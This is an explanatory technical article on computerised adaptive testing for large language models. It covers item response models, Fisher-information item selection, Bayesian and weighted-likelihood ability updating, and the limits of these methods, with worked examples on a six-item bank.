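# Computerised adaptive testing of large language models: item selection, ability updating, stopping rules and item reuse

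## What adaptive testing is and the response model behind it

Computerised adaptive testing measures ability by choosing each question based on the test-taker's earlier answers. A correct answer usually leads to a harder question and a wrong answer to an easier one. The test ends when the estimate of ability is precise enough, or after a set number of questions. The Graduate Management Admission Test and the American licensing examination for nurses both work this way. Researchers have since applied the method to large language models, the text-generating AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Evaluators have mostly scored these models on long, fixed lists of questions.

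One reason to use adaptive testing is that a shorter test costs less. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans*, cite a 2023 figure of more than 4,000 hours of graphics-processor time, or $10,000 in access fees, for running a single model through all of HELM, a large collection of language tests. But two language models that take an adaptive test answer different questions, so counting correct answers doesn't compare them fairly. Comparing them requires a statistical model of how ability and difficulty together produce an answer, and the final score can be no better than that statistical model.

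### From benchmark scores to a response matrix

A benchmark is a fixed set of scored questions or tasks, which test theorists call items. A model's score is usually the share of items it answers correctly, so every item counts the same.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, and every current model passes the same 700 and fails the same 100. All scores then fall between 70% and 90%, and only the remaining 200 items distinguish the models. The other 800 still have to be run, even though an evaluator could have predicted their results. Which items are useful depends on the models being compared, so no single list of items can be deleted for every test. A simple arithmetic problem that strong models never miss may separate two weak ones.

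A fixed test has to serve people of all abilities. Weiss (2011), in *Better Data From Better Measurements Using Computerized Adaptive Testing*, describes how builders of such tests tend to pick highly discriminating items of average difficulty, which makes scores precise for people near the average and much less precise for people far from it. A benchmark built the same way would measure the strongest language models badly, and those are often the ones an evaluator most wants to compare.

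Working out which items are useful for which models requires each model's answer to each item. Stanford AIMS Lab, which publishes a textbook on AI measurement, starts from the point that every AI evaluation ends in a table of answers, called a response matrix. Each row is a system, each column is an item, and each cell holds 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. These matrices can be large, and the post *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* uses the answers of 192 language models to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. A model's benchmark score is the average of its row. The average of a column is the share of models that answered that item correctly, and comparing the column with the row averages shows whether those models are generally the stronger ones.

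### Three response models

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of models that give the probability of a 1 in any cell of this matrix. The simplest dates from 1960 and carries the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It has a single number for each test-taker, the ability θ, and a single number for each item, the difficulty b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

The chance that a model answers an item correctly depends only on the gap between the model's ability, θ, and the item's difficulty, b. When the two are equal, the chance is one half. A model with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of success on an item with b = 0.

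The formula also quantifies how poorly very easy items distinguish between models. Two models with abilities of 0 and 1 have a 38% and a 62% chance of answering an item of difficulty 0.5 correctly, so a single answer gives some evidence about which model produced it. On an item of difficulty −5, their chances are 99.3% and 99.8%, and hundreds of answers would hardly separate them.

Items of equal difficulty can still differ in how sharply they divide strong from weak. The two-parameter model, which The Psychometrics Centre's *Whats' beyond Concerto* (2014), a set of lecture slides from Cambridge, credits to Allan Birnbaum's work of 1968, adds a discrimination a:

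P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The larger a is, the more steeply the curve rises around b. For a model with θ = 1 and an item with b = 0, the chance of success is 88% if a = 2 and only 62% if a = 0.5. Plausible wrong options can raise an item's discrimination. A faulty item can have negative discrimination, which means that stronger models fail it more often than weaker ones. Zhuang and colleagues give an example from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, that Rodriguez and colleagues found in 2021. The question is why demand for rentals decreased, and the recorded answer is that demand for better housing increased. An annotation error gave this item the most negative discrimination of those they inspected.

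Multiple-choice questions bring in luck. Birnbaum's three-parameter model therefore has a floor c, the guessing parameter:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

If a question has four equally plausible options, the guessing parameter c would be about 0.25. With a = 1 and b = 0, a model with θ = −3 then has a 29% chance of answering correctly, compared with 5% under the two-parameter formula. At θ = b the chance is 62.5%, halfway between c and 1, so the difficulty b is no longer the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The value of c also doesn't have to equal one over the number of options. Zhuang and colleagues give the example of a medical question that describes anorexia nervosa so typically that common sense is nearly enough to answer it.

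In the Rasch model, the number of correct answers on a given set of items contains all the information in the data about ability, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Learning*, a chapter of the same textbook, explains. The other two models have more parameters and fit more kinds of item, but they lose this property. Under the two-parameter model, if two language models get the same number of correct answers on the same items, the one that passed the more discriminating items gets the higher ability estimate. That may well be fairer, but it makes the score depend on estimated discriminations.

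Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion* reports that the Rasch and two-parameter models, formulas used to test schoolchildren, also fit AI benchmark data well. It attributes this to the form of the data, which consist of right-or-wrong answers to items of varying difficulty, rather than to any likeness between machines and people. The meaning of "probability" in these formulas depends on the language model's settings. By default, a language model picks its words partly at random. In one demonstration by Zhuang and colleagues, ChatGPT gave four different answers, one of them correct, when asked the same mathematics question five times. With that randomness switched off, a model's answer to a given item hardly varies, so a 73% chance means that such a model passes about 73% of items with those parameters.

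### A scale without a natural zero

Ability in these models has no fixed origin. Add 100 to every ability and every difficulty, and each gap θ − b stays as it was, and with it every predicted answer. The unit is just as arbitrary. In the two-parameter model one can double all abilities and difficulties, halve all discriminations, and again change nothing observable. (Some authors also multiply a by a constant of 1.7, to bring the curve close to the one based on the normal distribution. A discrimination of 1 in their tables equals 1.7 in the formulas without the constant.)

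Test designers have to choose the zero point and unit of the ability scale. They can set zero at the average ability of the calibration group, the test-takers whose earlier answers were used to estimate the item parameters, or they can fix the difficulty of a single item as an anchor. If zero is the group's average and the unit is its standard deviation, an ability of 1.6 means 1.6 standard deviations above that average. Because the score is relative to the group, a model that scores 1.6 against systems from 2023 might score below zero against those from 2026 without having changed.

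The scale makes it possible to compare models that answered different questions. Suppose model A answers 20 items of difficulty 0, model B answers 20 items of difficulty 2, and each gets ten right. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but the Rasch model estimates A's ability as 0 and B's as 2. It predicts that A would pass about 12% of B's items and B about 88% of A's, although neither was tested on the other's items.

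This depends on two conditions. First, the item difficulties must be on a common scale, either because the same group of models answered all the items or because shared items or shared test-takers link the separate sets. Zhuang and colleagues want to use such links to reconcile whole benchmarks, as when a medical system scores 20% on one and 99% on another. Second, the response model must hold for the particular language models being tested. If B's training data had included its 20 hard questions, its ten correct answers would partly reflect memory, but the formula would still give it an ability of 2.

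### What the model assumes

The Psychometrics Centre's slides set out three assumptions that the three response models share. The first is that a single ability accounts for the answers. Few benchmarks satisfy this strictly, but in practice it is enough for one ability to dominate. A set that mixes algebra with French history yields one θ that blends two skills. This is a bigger problem in an adaptive test than in a fixed one, because the software may give one model mostly algebra and another mostly history, and their scores would then blend the two skills in different proportions.

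The second assumption, local independence, means that once ability is known, the answer to one item gives no information about the answer to another. This lets the software multiply probabilities, so a model with a 70% chance of passing one item and a 40% chance of passing another has a 28% chance of passing both. Every ability estimate is calculated from long products of this kind. The standard counterexample is a set of questions about a shared passage. If a model misreads a passage with five questions, it may fail all five, and these failures are then counted as five pieces of evidence when they amount to little more than one, which makes the stated error of the score too small.

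The last assumption is that the chance of success never falls as ability rises. The SQuAD item about rentals violates this assumption. Calibration, which estimates the item parameters before any adaptive test, includes checking all three assumptions against data.

### The five parts of an adaptive test

Weiss and Kingsbury, in a paper of 1984 that later builders of adaptive tests still follow, divided the procedure into five components.

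1. A calibrated item bank. This is the pool of items from which the test draws, each with estimates of its difficulty and, depending on the response model, its discrimination and guessing parameter.
2. A starting value. Before the first answer the software knows nothing about the test-taker, so it commonly assumes average ability and begins with an item of middling difficulty. Earlier results, where they exist, can supply a better guess.
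3. A selection rule. The software looks through the unused items for the one whose answer should sharpen the current estimate most. The standard yardstick is Fisher information, which favours discriminating items with difficulties near the estimated ability.
4. An update. After each answer the software re-estimates ability from all the answers so far, using the response model.
5. A stopping rule. The test ends when the standard error, the stated uncertainty of the estimate, falls below a target, or after a fixed number of items. Where the purpose is only to pass or fail the test-taker, it can end once the estimate lies clearly on one side of the threshold.

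An adaptive test repeatedly selects an item, updates the language model's score and checks whether to stop. All three steps use the item parameters, so an error in an item's discrimination parameter affects which questions the model receives, how far each answer moves its score, and how soon the score counts as precise enough to stop.

### From examinations to language models

The idea of adaptive testing predates the computers needed to carry it out. In 1951 Turnbull proposed research on tests fitted to the individual and coined the phrase "tailored testing". Frederic Lord of the Educational Testing Service published his theory of test scores in 1952, and Birnbaum's logistic models appeared in 1968 in a volume by Lord and Melvin Novick. In the 1960s Lord began trying out rules for choosing items, some borrowed from bioassay, where experimenters adjust a dose according to how the last subject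 responded. Later work by Lord and David Weiss in the 1970s made adaptive testing a practical alternative to printed tests.

Machine-learning researchers adopted the response models before the adaptive loop. *Efficient and Robust Model Benchmarks with Item Response Theory and Adaptive Testing* (Song and Flach, 2021) combined the two to benchmark machine-learning models. Zhuang and colleagues applied the loop to large language models in June 2023, in the first version of their 2025 paper. That version took its item parameters from human students' answers and tested six language models, so the models' scores were on a scale defined by the students.

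By 2025 the argument had broadened. Zhuang and colleagues begin with the 85.7% that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored on a benchmark of medical questions. The remaining 14.3% could come from gaps in the model's knowledge, passing lapses or bad questions, and accuracy alone doesn't show which. Item parameters can help by exposing mislabelled questions and odd patterns, such as a model failing easy items but passing nearly impossible ones, perhaps because it has seen the hard ones before. Estimating ability as an unknown quantity also gives the score a standard error. Tailoring the test to each model then avoids asking questions whose results are already predictable.

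All this assumes that parameters estimated on some models apply to others. Zhuang and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that most language models share an architecture, a training objective and much of their training text. They cite a 2023 study by Ye and colleagues, who predicted the performance of language models from records of earlier experiments and explained over 95% of the variance. That is indirect support at best, because one can predict how well a model of a given family and size will do on a task without knowing whether a particular question is as hard for it as for its predecessors. In Zhuang and colleagues' own trial, with 20 models on the MATH benchmark, adaptive selection reproduced the full ranking better than random selection did. However, that ranking was based on plain accuracy, a measure whose reliability they dispute.

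Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*. They argue that it is a fundamental error to treat a language model's score on a human test as evidence of a human trait, and they call for tests designed for AI. This objection applies more to the student-calibrated scale of 2023 than to the later proposal, in which item parameters are estimated from AI models' answers. Zhuang and colleagues concede part of the objection, noting that questions hard for people can be trivial for language models, while comparing 9.12 with 9.9 can confuse them. They leave open whether human psychometrics will fully apply to AI or whether AI will need its own "Machine Psychometrics".

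## Choosing the next item by Fisher information

Fisher information, the standard criterion for choosing items, comes from statistical estimation theory. The software can calculate it from the item's parameters and the current ability estimate before the language model answers.

### Deriving the formula

Let P be the probability that a model of ability θ passes an item, and let y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The logarithm of the probability of the observed answer is

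ℓ(θ) = y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)

The slope of this function measures how strongly the answer pulls the ability estimate up or down. If P′ is the slope of the item's response curve, then

ℓ′(θ) = P′(y − P) / [P(1 − P)]

Unexpected answers pull hardest. When P is 0.9, a failure pulls nine times as hard as a pass. The upward and downward pulls average out to zero, because y equals P on average, so statisticians square them first and then take the average. That average square is the Fisher information. Since the average of (y − P)² is P(1 − P), the expression simplifies to the form that Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing*, give for any response model:

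I(θ) = (P′)² / [P(1 − P)]

The numerator grows with the speed at which the chance of success changes with ability, and the denominator is the random variation in a right-or-wrong answer. In the two-parameter model P′ = aP(1 − P), and the formula becomes

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

The product P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half, which happens at θ = b. The item's information therefore peaks there at a²/4, and it approaches zero when a pass or a failure is nearly certain.

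Doubling an item's discrimination (a) quadruples its peak information but narrows the peak. When ability equals difficulty, an item with a = 2 has information of 1.00, against 0.25 for an item with a = 1. When ability is two units from the difficulty, the item with a = 2 provides less information, 0.07 against 0.10.

Multiple-choice questions need the three-parameter formula, which takes account of the guessing parameter c:

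I(θ) = a² × [(1 − P)/P] × [(P − c)/(1 − c)]²

With c = 0, this reduces to the two-parameter formula. Guessing lowers the peak because a correct answer may be luck, which makes it weaker evidence of ability. At c = 0.25 the peak is about 0.155a², 38% lower than at c = 0.

The loss is uneven. A weak model's correct answers are mostly lucky, while a strong model mostly earns its passes. For an item with a = 1 and c = 0.25, guessing removes about 74% of the information two units below the item's difficulty, but only 27% two units above it. The peak therefore moves above b, to

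θ = b + (1/a) log[(1 + √(1 + 8c)) / 2]

For c = 0.25, an item is most informative at ability b + 0.31/a, where a model has a 68% chance of answering correctly. The common advice to give each model questions it has a 50% chance of answering correctly is therefore slightly wrong for multiple-choice benchmarks.

### Why information adds up

Under local independence, the probabilities of separate answers multiply, so their logarithms add, and so do the slopes of those logarithms with respect to ability. Squaring the total slope gives a square for each item and a cross-product for each pair. The cross-products average zero, so the test's information is the sum of the items' information values. This also holds in an adaptive test, because although the choice of an item depends on earlier answers, the slope for the next answer still averages zero once the item is chosen.

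This sum limits how precise an estimate can be. By a theorem called the Cramér–Rao inequality, no unbiased estimate of ability from a given set of items can have a variance below one over their summed information. The maximum likelihood estimate, which is the ability that makes the observed answers most probable, approaches this limit as the test gets longer. Test software therefore reports

SE = 1 / √(sum of I(θ) over the items given)

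Halving the standard error (SE) takes four times the information. An SE of 0.3 requires total information of 11.1, which 12 items with a = 2 would supply if each were perfectly matched to the model's ability. With a = 1, it would take 45 equally well-matched items. Partchev (2004) notes in *A visual guide to item response theory* that an evaluator can make such calculations before any testing.

The textbook proofs assume a list of items fixed in advance. *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models* (Hua-Hua Chang and Zhiliang Ying, 2009) shows that, under certain conditions, the estimate still converges on the true ability and its errors still approach a normal distribution when each item is chosen using earlier answers. But these results apply to long tests. After four or five answers, the formula for the standard error is only an approximation, and the software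 has to evaluate it at the estimated ability because the true ability is unknown.

### The maximum-information rule on a bank of six items

The software calculates the Fisher information, I(θ), for every unused item at the current ability estimate and gives the model the item with the highest value. Frederic Lord argued for this selection rule in the 1970s, and it remains the most common one.

The table applies it to a small bank under the two-parameter model, first at θ = 0 and then at θ = 0.53.

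| Item | a | b | Chance of success at θ = 0 | Information at θ = 0 | Information at θ = 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | −1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| B | 1.5 | 0 | 50% | 0.56 | 0.48 (used) |
| C | 2.0 | 1 | 12% | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| D | 1.2 | 0.5 | 35% | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| E | 0.6 | 0 | 50% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| F | 2.0 | 2 | 2% | 0.07 | 0.19 |

At the starting ability estimate of 0, item B has the most information, so the test selects it first. Item E has the same difficulty as B but less than a sixth of its information, so matching difficulty to ability isn't enough to make an item informative. Item C is hard for a model of ability 0, which would fail it seven times in eight, but its high discrimination still puts it second.

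Suppose the model passes B. If the software started from a normal distribution of ability with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the pass raises the ability estimate to 0.53. The estimate is now much closer to C's difficulty, so C's information nearly doubles to 0.81, more than twice that of D, and the software selects C as the second item.

If the model had failed B, the estimate would have dropped to −0.53, and the rule would have selected D next, even though D is harder than B. The bank limits how far the test can adapt. Its only easy item, A, isn't very steep, so at −0.53 it has information of 0.24, just below D's 0.25.

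The table also shows that returns diminish quickly. At θ = 0.53, items B, C and D have a combined information of 1.65, which gives a standard error of 0.78. Adding the remaining three items would double the length of the test but reduce the standard error only to 0.69.

If all items have the same discrimination, the calculation reduces to picking the item whose difficulty is nearest the current ability estimate. This applies to the Rasch model and to *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026), which tests language models using one discrimination value for the whole bank. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) let discrimination vary and apply the two-parameter rule above, unchanged. To see how much the choice of items depends on ability, they simulated a training run using items from HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense sentence completion, with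 ability rising from −7 to +7 over 50 saved versions of a model. The most informative items changed from very easy at the start to very hard at the end, so no short fixed list would have suited the whole run.

Hofmann and colleagues found that many items with low discrimination were mislabelled. Selecting items by Fisher information tends to leave such items out, because information grows with the square of discrimination (a²), but it also tends to select items whose discrimination the calibration has overestimated. When a test measures several abilities at once, information becomes a matrix, so the software needs a further criterion to rank items.

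### When the estimate is wrong

All these calculations use the estimated ability, which is least reliable at the start of the test. For example, a model whose true ability is −1 has an 18% chance of passing B. If it passes, the estimate rises to 0.53 and the software selects C, which has information of 0.81 at that estimate. At the model's true ability, C has information of only 0.07. The model will almost certainly fail it, so the question is largely wasted.

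This error affects steep items most because their information is concentrated in a narrow range of ability. For two items of difficulty 0, one with a = 3 and the other with a = 1, the steep item gives nine times as much information at θ = 0. The advantage disappears once the true ability is about 1.3 units away, and at two units the flat item gives nearly five times as much. If abilities follow a standard normal distribution, about 19% of models lie more than 1.3 units from the average, so the steep item is a poor first choice for them, though a good one for most models.

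Barrada, Olea and colleagues, in *Item Selection Rules in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2009), describe two further problems with the maximum-information rule. First, under the three-parameter model the likelihood of the answers can have several local peaks, so quite different abilities explain the answers almost equally well, but the rule uses only one of them. Second, Fisher information measures how well an item separates an ability from those very close to it, but early in a test the software needs to separate abilities that are far apart.

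### Averaging over plausible abilities

Several alternative rules judge an item over a range of abilities instead of at a single point. Chang and Ying proposed the best known of them in 1996, in *A Global Information Approach to Computerized Adaptive Testing*. It uses Kullback–Leibler information, which compares the current estimate θ̂ with a rival value θ:

K(θ) = P(θ̂) log[P(θ̂)/P(θ)] + (1 − P(θ̂)) log[(1 − P(θ̂))/(1 − P(θ))]

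K(θ) is the average strength of the evidence that an answer would provide for θ̂ over θ if θ̂ were the true ability. The software adds up K(θ) over the interval from θ̂ − δ to θ̂ + δ and selects the item with the largest total. The interval narrows as answers accumulate, commonly with δ = 3/√t after t answers, which gives 3 after the first answer, 1 after nine and 0.5 after 36. When θ is close to θ̂, K(θ) is approximately half the Fisher information times the squared distance between them, so in a long test this rule chooses the same items as maximising Fisher information.

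A simpler remedy keeps Fisher information but averages it over the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each ability is given the answers so far:

average information = ∫ I(θ) p(θ | answers) dθ

The average still rests on Fisher information, which *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing* (2025) describes as an inaccurate guide to precision when a test-taker has answered few items. A third rule avoids it and works directly with the quantity that the test is supposed to reduce, the variance of the posterior. For each unused item the software computes the posterior twice, once as if the model had passed and once as if it had failed, and weights the two variances by the probability of each outcome:

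expected variance = p × Var(θ | pass) + (1 − p) × Var(θ | fail)

Here p is the chance of success averaged over the current posterior. The software selects the item with the smallest expected variance, an idea that goes back to Owen (1975). *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026), which uses an ability scale with fixed ends, found this method slightly more accurate than maximum information. The root-mean-square error was 0.0528 for expected variance, 0.0569 for maximum information and 0.0776 for random selection. Updating the estimate and choosing the next item from a bank of 60 took 23 microseconds with expected variance and 12 with maximum information. That difference is negligible compared with the time a language model needs to answer a question.

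On the six-item bank, all three alternatives would begin with C instead of B. Under a standard normal prior, the average information is 0.45 for C and 0.40 for B. The expected variance falls from 1 to 0.710 with C and to 0.719 with B. The Kullback–Leibler totals with δ = 3 are 4.1 for C and 3.7 for B. C does well here because a model of ability 0 would probably fail it, and a failure would nearly rule out abilities of 2 or 3. If the interval is narrowed to δ = 1, B has the higher total.

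These rules protect against a wrong ability estimate, but they don't necessarily save highly discriminating items for later. Chang and Ying suggested that an item with low discrimination may be the better choice when little is known about the ability. But in simulations with banks of 500 items, Barrada and colleagues found that most of the alternatives picked items with higher discrimination than maximum information did. Over a wide interval of ability, an item with a high information peak far from the estimate can score higher than one that is moderately informative at the estimate.

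Their own remedy replaced the ordinary average of Fisher information over the interval with a geometric mean, which multiplies the values instead of adding them. An item that gives almost no information at even one point in the interval then gets a low score. This rule did start with less discriminating items, and it was more accurate than maximum information once the test had more than five items. The gain was very small in banks where difficulty and discrimination were unrelated, and larger where harder items also tended to be more discriminating.

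### How much the alternatives gain

The improvements are mostly limited to the early part of the test. Chang and Ying tried their rule on 254 items from an American reading assessment, with simulated test-takers at four levels of ability. It reduced bias at abilities of −2 and −1 but made no real difference at 1 and 2. Mean squared error improved clearly only at −2. At the other levels it improved only early in the test, and the benefit had essentially gone after 30 items. In 2000, Chen, Ankenmann and Chang reported even smaller benefits in *A Comparison of Item Selection Rules at the Early Stages*. Four alternatives were marginally better than maximum information early in the test at abilities of −3 and −2, but none had an advantage in tests longer than ten items.

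A few answers are enough to correct a wrong early estimate, and a few badly chosen items have little effect in a test of 30 or 40. This is probably why recent tests of language models have kept the simple rule. The simulations show hardly any difference between the rules by 30 items, and ATLAS, the adaptive test built for five benchmarks in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), gives every model at least that many. The case for an alternative is stronger in very short tests of weak models, such as a ten-item check early in training. The simulations drew their answers from the response model itself, so they can't show which rule works best for language models whose answers don't fit it.

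### Holding steep items back

Another approach is to save the highly discriminating items until the ability estimate is good enough to use them well. In the a-stratified method, which Chang and Ying published in 1999, the software sorts the bank into layers by discrimination. The test starts in the layer with the lowest values and moves up. Within each layer, the software picks the item whose difficulty is closest to the current estimate. *Maximum information stratification method for controlling item exposure in computerized adaptive testing* (Barrada, Mazuela and Olea, 2006) presents a variant that sorts items by maximum information, which also takes guessing into account.

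This method loses information on the six-item bank. The bank divides into three layers of two, with A and E at the bottom, B and D in the middle, and C and F at the top. A three-item test with one item from each layer starts with E, the least discriminating item in the bank. At θ = 0.53, the test's total information can't exceed 1.38, compared with 1.65 for B, C and D. The method can make up for this loss only if the early items prevent worse choices later.

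Stratification can also leave too little room for the steep items at the end of the test. Gu, Ling and Qu (2019), in *A Modified a-Stratified Method for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, report that this reduced precision in earlier research, and that taking more items from the upper layers improves it. Because a poor estimate recovers quickly, precision alone is a weak reason to stratify. The method is useful mainly because it spreads use across the bank, so that the same few steep items don't appear in every test.

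### Choosing the first item

Tests that begin by assuming average ability differ in how they pick the first item. *Chained computerized adaptive testing for the Force Concept Inventory* (2024), which tests physics students, selects the item with the most information at the mean of the assumed ability distribution, normally zero. ATLAS also starts at zero but picks the item with the nearest difficulty, then draws later items at random from the five most informative. In the six-item bank, B and E tie under the nearest-difficulty rule, although B has six times the information of E, but one weak item hardly matters when at least 29 more will follow.

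Starting every test from the same ability estimate gives every model the same first question, unless item selection includes some randomness. Barrada and colleagues drew the starting estimate at random between −0.5 and 0.5. On the six-item bank, this would make C the first item in about three tests out of ten, because C gives more information than B when the estimate is above 0.19.

A more cautious option is the "spanning" strategy in the software library torch-measure, which first gives items spread evenly over the range of difficulty, ten by default, and then switches to maximum information. Under the Rasch model, ten items spaced evenly from −3 to 3 have a total information of 1.40 for a model of ability 0, compared with 2.50 for ten items of difficulty 0. For a model of ability 3, the spread-out items are better, with 0.87 against 0.45. Spanning therefore makes sense when the models to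 be tested range from barely trained to very strong, but it wastes several questions on each model when they are all close to the average of the calibration group.

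## Updating the ability estimate after each answer

The Psychometrics Centre lists four standard ways of updating the ability estimate: maximum likelihood, the posterior mode, the posterior mean and weighted likelihood. All four start from the likelihood function.

### The likelihood of the answers

The likelihood is the probability of the observed answers, treated as a function of the unknown ability. If the language model has answered n items, with yⱼ = 1 for a correct answer to item j and 0 for a wrong one, local independence gives

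L(θ) = ∏ Pⱼ(θ)^yⱼ × [1 − Pⱼ(θ)]^(1 − yⱼ)

Each correct answer multiplies the likelihood of a given ability by the chance that a model of that ability passes the item, and each wrong answer multiplies it by the chance of failing. The item parameters come from the calibration and stay fixed, so ability is the only unknown. The uncertainty that the software reports therefore leaves out any error in those parameters.

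In practice the software works with the logarithm of this product. Under the two-parameter model, its slope is

S(θ) = Σ aⱼ[yⱼ − Pⱼ(θ)]

A correct answer pushes the estimate up by a(1 − P) and a wrong answer pushes it down by aP.

### Maximum likelihood and its missing values

The maximum likelihood estimate is the ability at which the upward and downward pushes cancel. Suppose a model passes item B of the six-item bank (a = 1.5, b = 0) and then fails item C (a = 2, b = 1). At θ = 0.46, the pass on B pushes up by 0.50 and the failure on C pushes down by 0.50, so the estimate is 0.46.

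After a correct answer to B alone, the likelihood has no maximum. It is 0.50 at an ability of 0, 0.82 at 1 and 0.95 at 2, and it keeps rising with ability, so the estimate is infinite. The same happens whenever all the answers so far are correct, and when all are wrong the estimate is minus infinity. This is common early in a test. A model with a 50% chance of answering each item correctly will get its first three items all right or all wrong a quarter of the time.

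The maximum-information rule can't choose an item when the ability estimate is infinite. The procedure in *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models* avoids this by delaying estimation until the model has given at least one correct and one wrong answer. Until then, it gives progressively harder items if the first answer was correct, or progressively easier ones if it was wrong. However, a strong language model may answer every item in an easy bank correctly, in which case estimation never begins.

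Guessing can also make the ability estimate infinite. Suppose a weak model answers two of ten identical four-option questions correctly, and each question has a guessing parameter of 0.25. Guessing alone would produce 2.5 correct answers on average, so lowering the ability always improves the fit, and the estimate is minus infinity even though the model got two questions right.

Even when it is finite, the maximum likelihood estimate is biased in short tests. *Hot on the Trail of Warm* (Bechger and Partchev, 2020) derives the leading term of this bias, −J/(2I²), where I is the summed information and J is the slope of I with respect to ability. This term is zero where the test's information peaks. If a model takes 30 Rasch items and has a 90% chance of passing each one, the formula gives an overestimate of about 0.15. An adaptive test keeps the bias small by matching items to ability.

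### Adding a prior

A prior distribution describes how plausible each ability is before the test. It is usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, then rescaling so that the total probability is 1, gives the posterior distribution.

The posterior mode is the ability at which the posterior is highest. With a standard normal prior it solves

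Σ aⱼ[yⱼ − Pⱼ(θ)] − θ = 0

The extra term, −θ, pulls harder towards zero the further the estimate is from zero, so the estimate always stays finite. After a correct answer to B, the mode is 0.49.

The posterior mean, also called the expected a posteriori (EAP) estimate, averages over all abilities instead of using the peak. Calculating it requires an integral, but *Adaptive EAP Estimation of Ability in a Microcomputer Environment* (Bock and Mislevy, 1982) showed that a sum over a grid of abilities was good enough. Before testing starts, the software stores the probability of a correct answer to each item at every grid point. After each answer, it adds the log-probability of that answer to the running total at each point, converts the totals back to likelihoods, multiplies by the prior weights, and takes the mean and standard deviation.

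This method needs no derivatives and no search for a maximum. It also gives the same result whatever the order of the answers. Owen's older procedure replaced the posterior with a normal curve after every item, and its result depended on the order.

### The six-item example on a grid

The calculation below uses 17 ability values from −4 to 4, spaced half a unit apart. The table lists some of the whole-number values and the share of the total weight at each.

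| Ability | Prior | After B right | B right, C wrong | B right, C right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.7% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| −1 | 12.1% | 4.4% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 19.9% | 19.9% | 26.9% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 12.1% | 19.8% | 15.1% | 28.6% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 5.1% | 0.9% | 13.1% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

At an ability of 1, for example, the prior weight is 0.121 and the chance of passing B is 0.818, which gives a product of 0.099. The products at all 17 points add up to 0.5, so the new weight is 0.099/0.5, or 0.198.

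The posterior mean is now 0.53, the estimate used to choose item C in the earlier example, and the posterior standard deviation has fallen from 1 to 0.85. The model's chance of passing C, averaged over this posterior, is 35%.

If the model fails, the posterior mean falls to 0.19, and if it passes, the mean rises to 1.17. The standard deviation is 0.71 in both cases. A pass moves the estimate nearly twice as far as a failure because it is the less likely result. Weighted by their probabilities, the two moves cancel exactly, because the current estimate of 0.53 is already the weighted average of the two possible new means. After a failure the selection rule picks D, with information of 0.35, and after a pass it picks F, with 0.54.

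### The pull towards the middle

A prior keeps the estimate finite by making extreme abilities implausible, and this also affects models whose abilities really are extreme. When the test is long enough for the posterior to be roughly normal, the average posterior mean for a model of ability θ is approximately

θ × I / (I + 1)

where I is the summed information and the 1 comes from the standard normal prior. With I = 11.1, which corresponds to a standard error of 0.3, a model of ability 3 would score about 2.75 on average, and one of ability −3 about −2.75.

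Bock and Mislevy measured this effect by simulating 100 adaptive tests at each ability from −3 to 3, in steps of 0.2. When the tests stopped at a posterior standard deviation of 0.3, the average estimates plotted against true ability lay close to a line with a slope of 0.9. Bock and Mislevy reported a bias of no more than about 0.1 for 95% of the population, although a slope of 0.9 implies a bias of about 0.2 at an ability of 2. Starting every test at a middle ability can increase the bias, because the test may end before the estimates reach an extreme ability.

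Dividing each score's distance from the mean by the slope would remove most of the bias, but Bock and Mislevy advise against it because it increases the average squared error over the whole population. The posterior mean has the smallest average squared error of any estimator if the test-takers' abilities follow the prior distribution.

That proviso is doubtful for new language models. The prior is usually centred on the calibration group, and a new model may be far stronger than anything in that group, so the prior pulls its score towards those of older systems. Models mostly keep their order if they all have the same prior and are measured with the same precision, but they may not if the precision differs. For example, if two models both have an ability of 2.5, one with summed information of 11.1 would score about 2.3, while one with summed information of only 4 would score 2.0. Such a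 difference in precision could easily arise in a fixed-length test whose bank runs short of hard items.

A wider prior pulls the estimate less strongly toward the prior mean. If the prior's standard deviation is 2 instead of 1, the 1 in the formula becomes 0.25, and the model of ability 3 gets an estimate of about 2.93. *Customizable Bayesian adaptive testing with Python* (Engicht, Bee and Koch, 2026) describes a package that accepts any continuous prior, including one estimated from an earlier sample of test-takers.

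### Warm's weighted likelihood

Thomas Warm proposed a way of keeping the estimate finite without assuming anything about the population. Warm (1989), in *Weighted Likelihood Estimation of Ability in Item Response Theory*, multiplies the likelihood by the square root of the test's information and finds the ability at which the product L(θ)√I(θ) is greatest. In the Rasch and two-parameter models the estimate solves

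Σ aⱼ[yⱼ − Pⱼ(θ)] + J(θ) / [2I(θ)] = 0

The additional term cancels the leading bias of maximum likelihood, though the three-parameter model needs a slightly different correction. It also keeps the estimate finite when the answers so far are all passes or all failures. After a run of passes, for example, the likelihood levels off at abilities far above the items' difficulty while the information falls towards zero, so their product has a peak. *On the Finiteness of the Weighted Likelihood Estimator of Ability* (Verhelst and Magis, 2016) proves that the estimate is finite for the one-, two-, three- and four-parameter logistic models.

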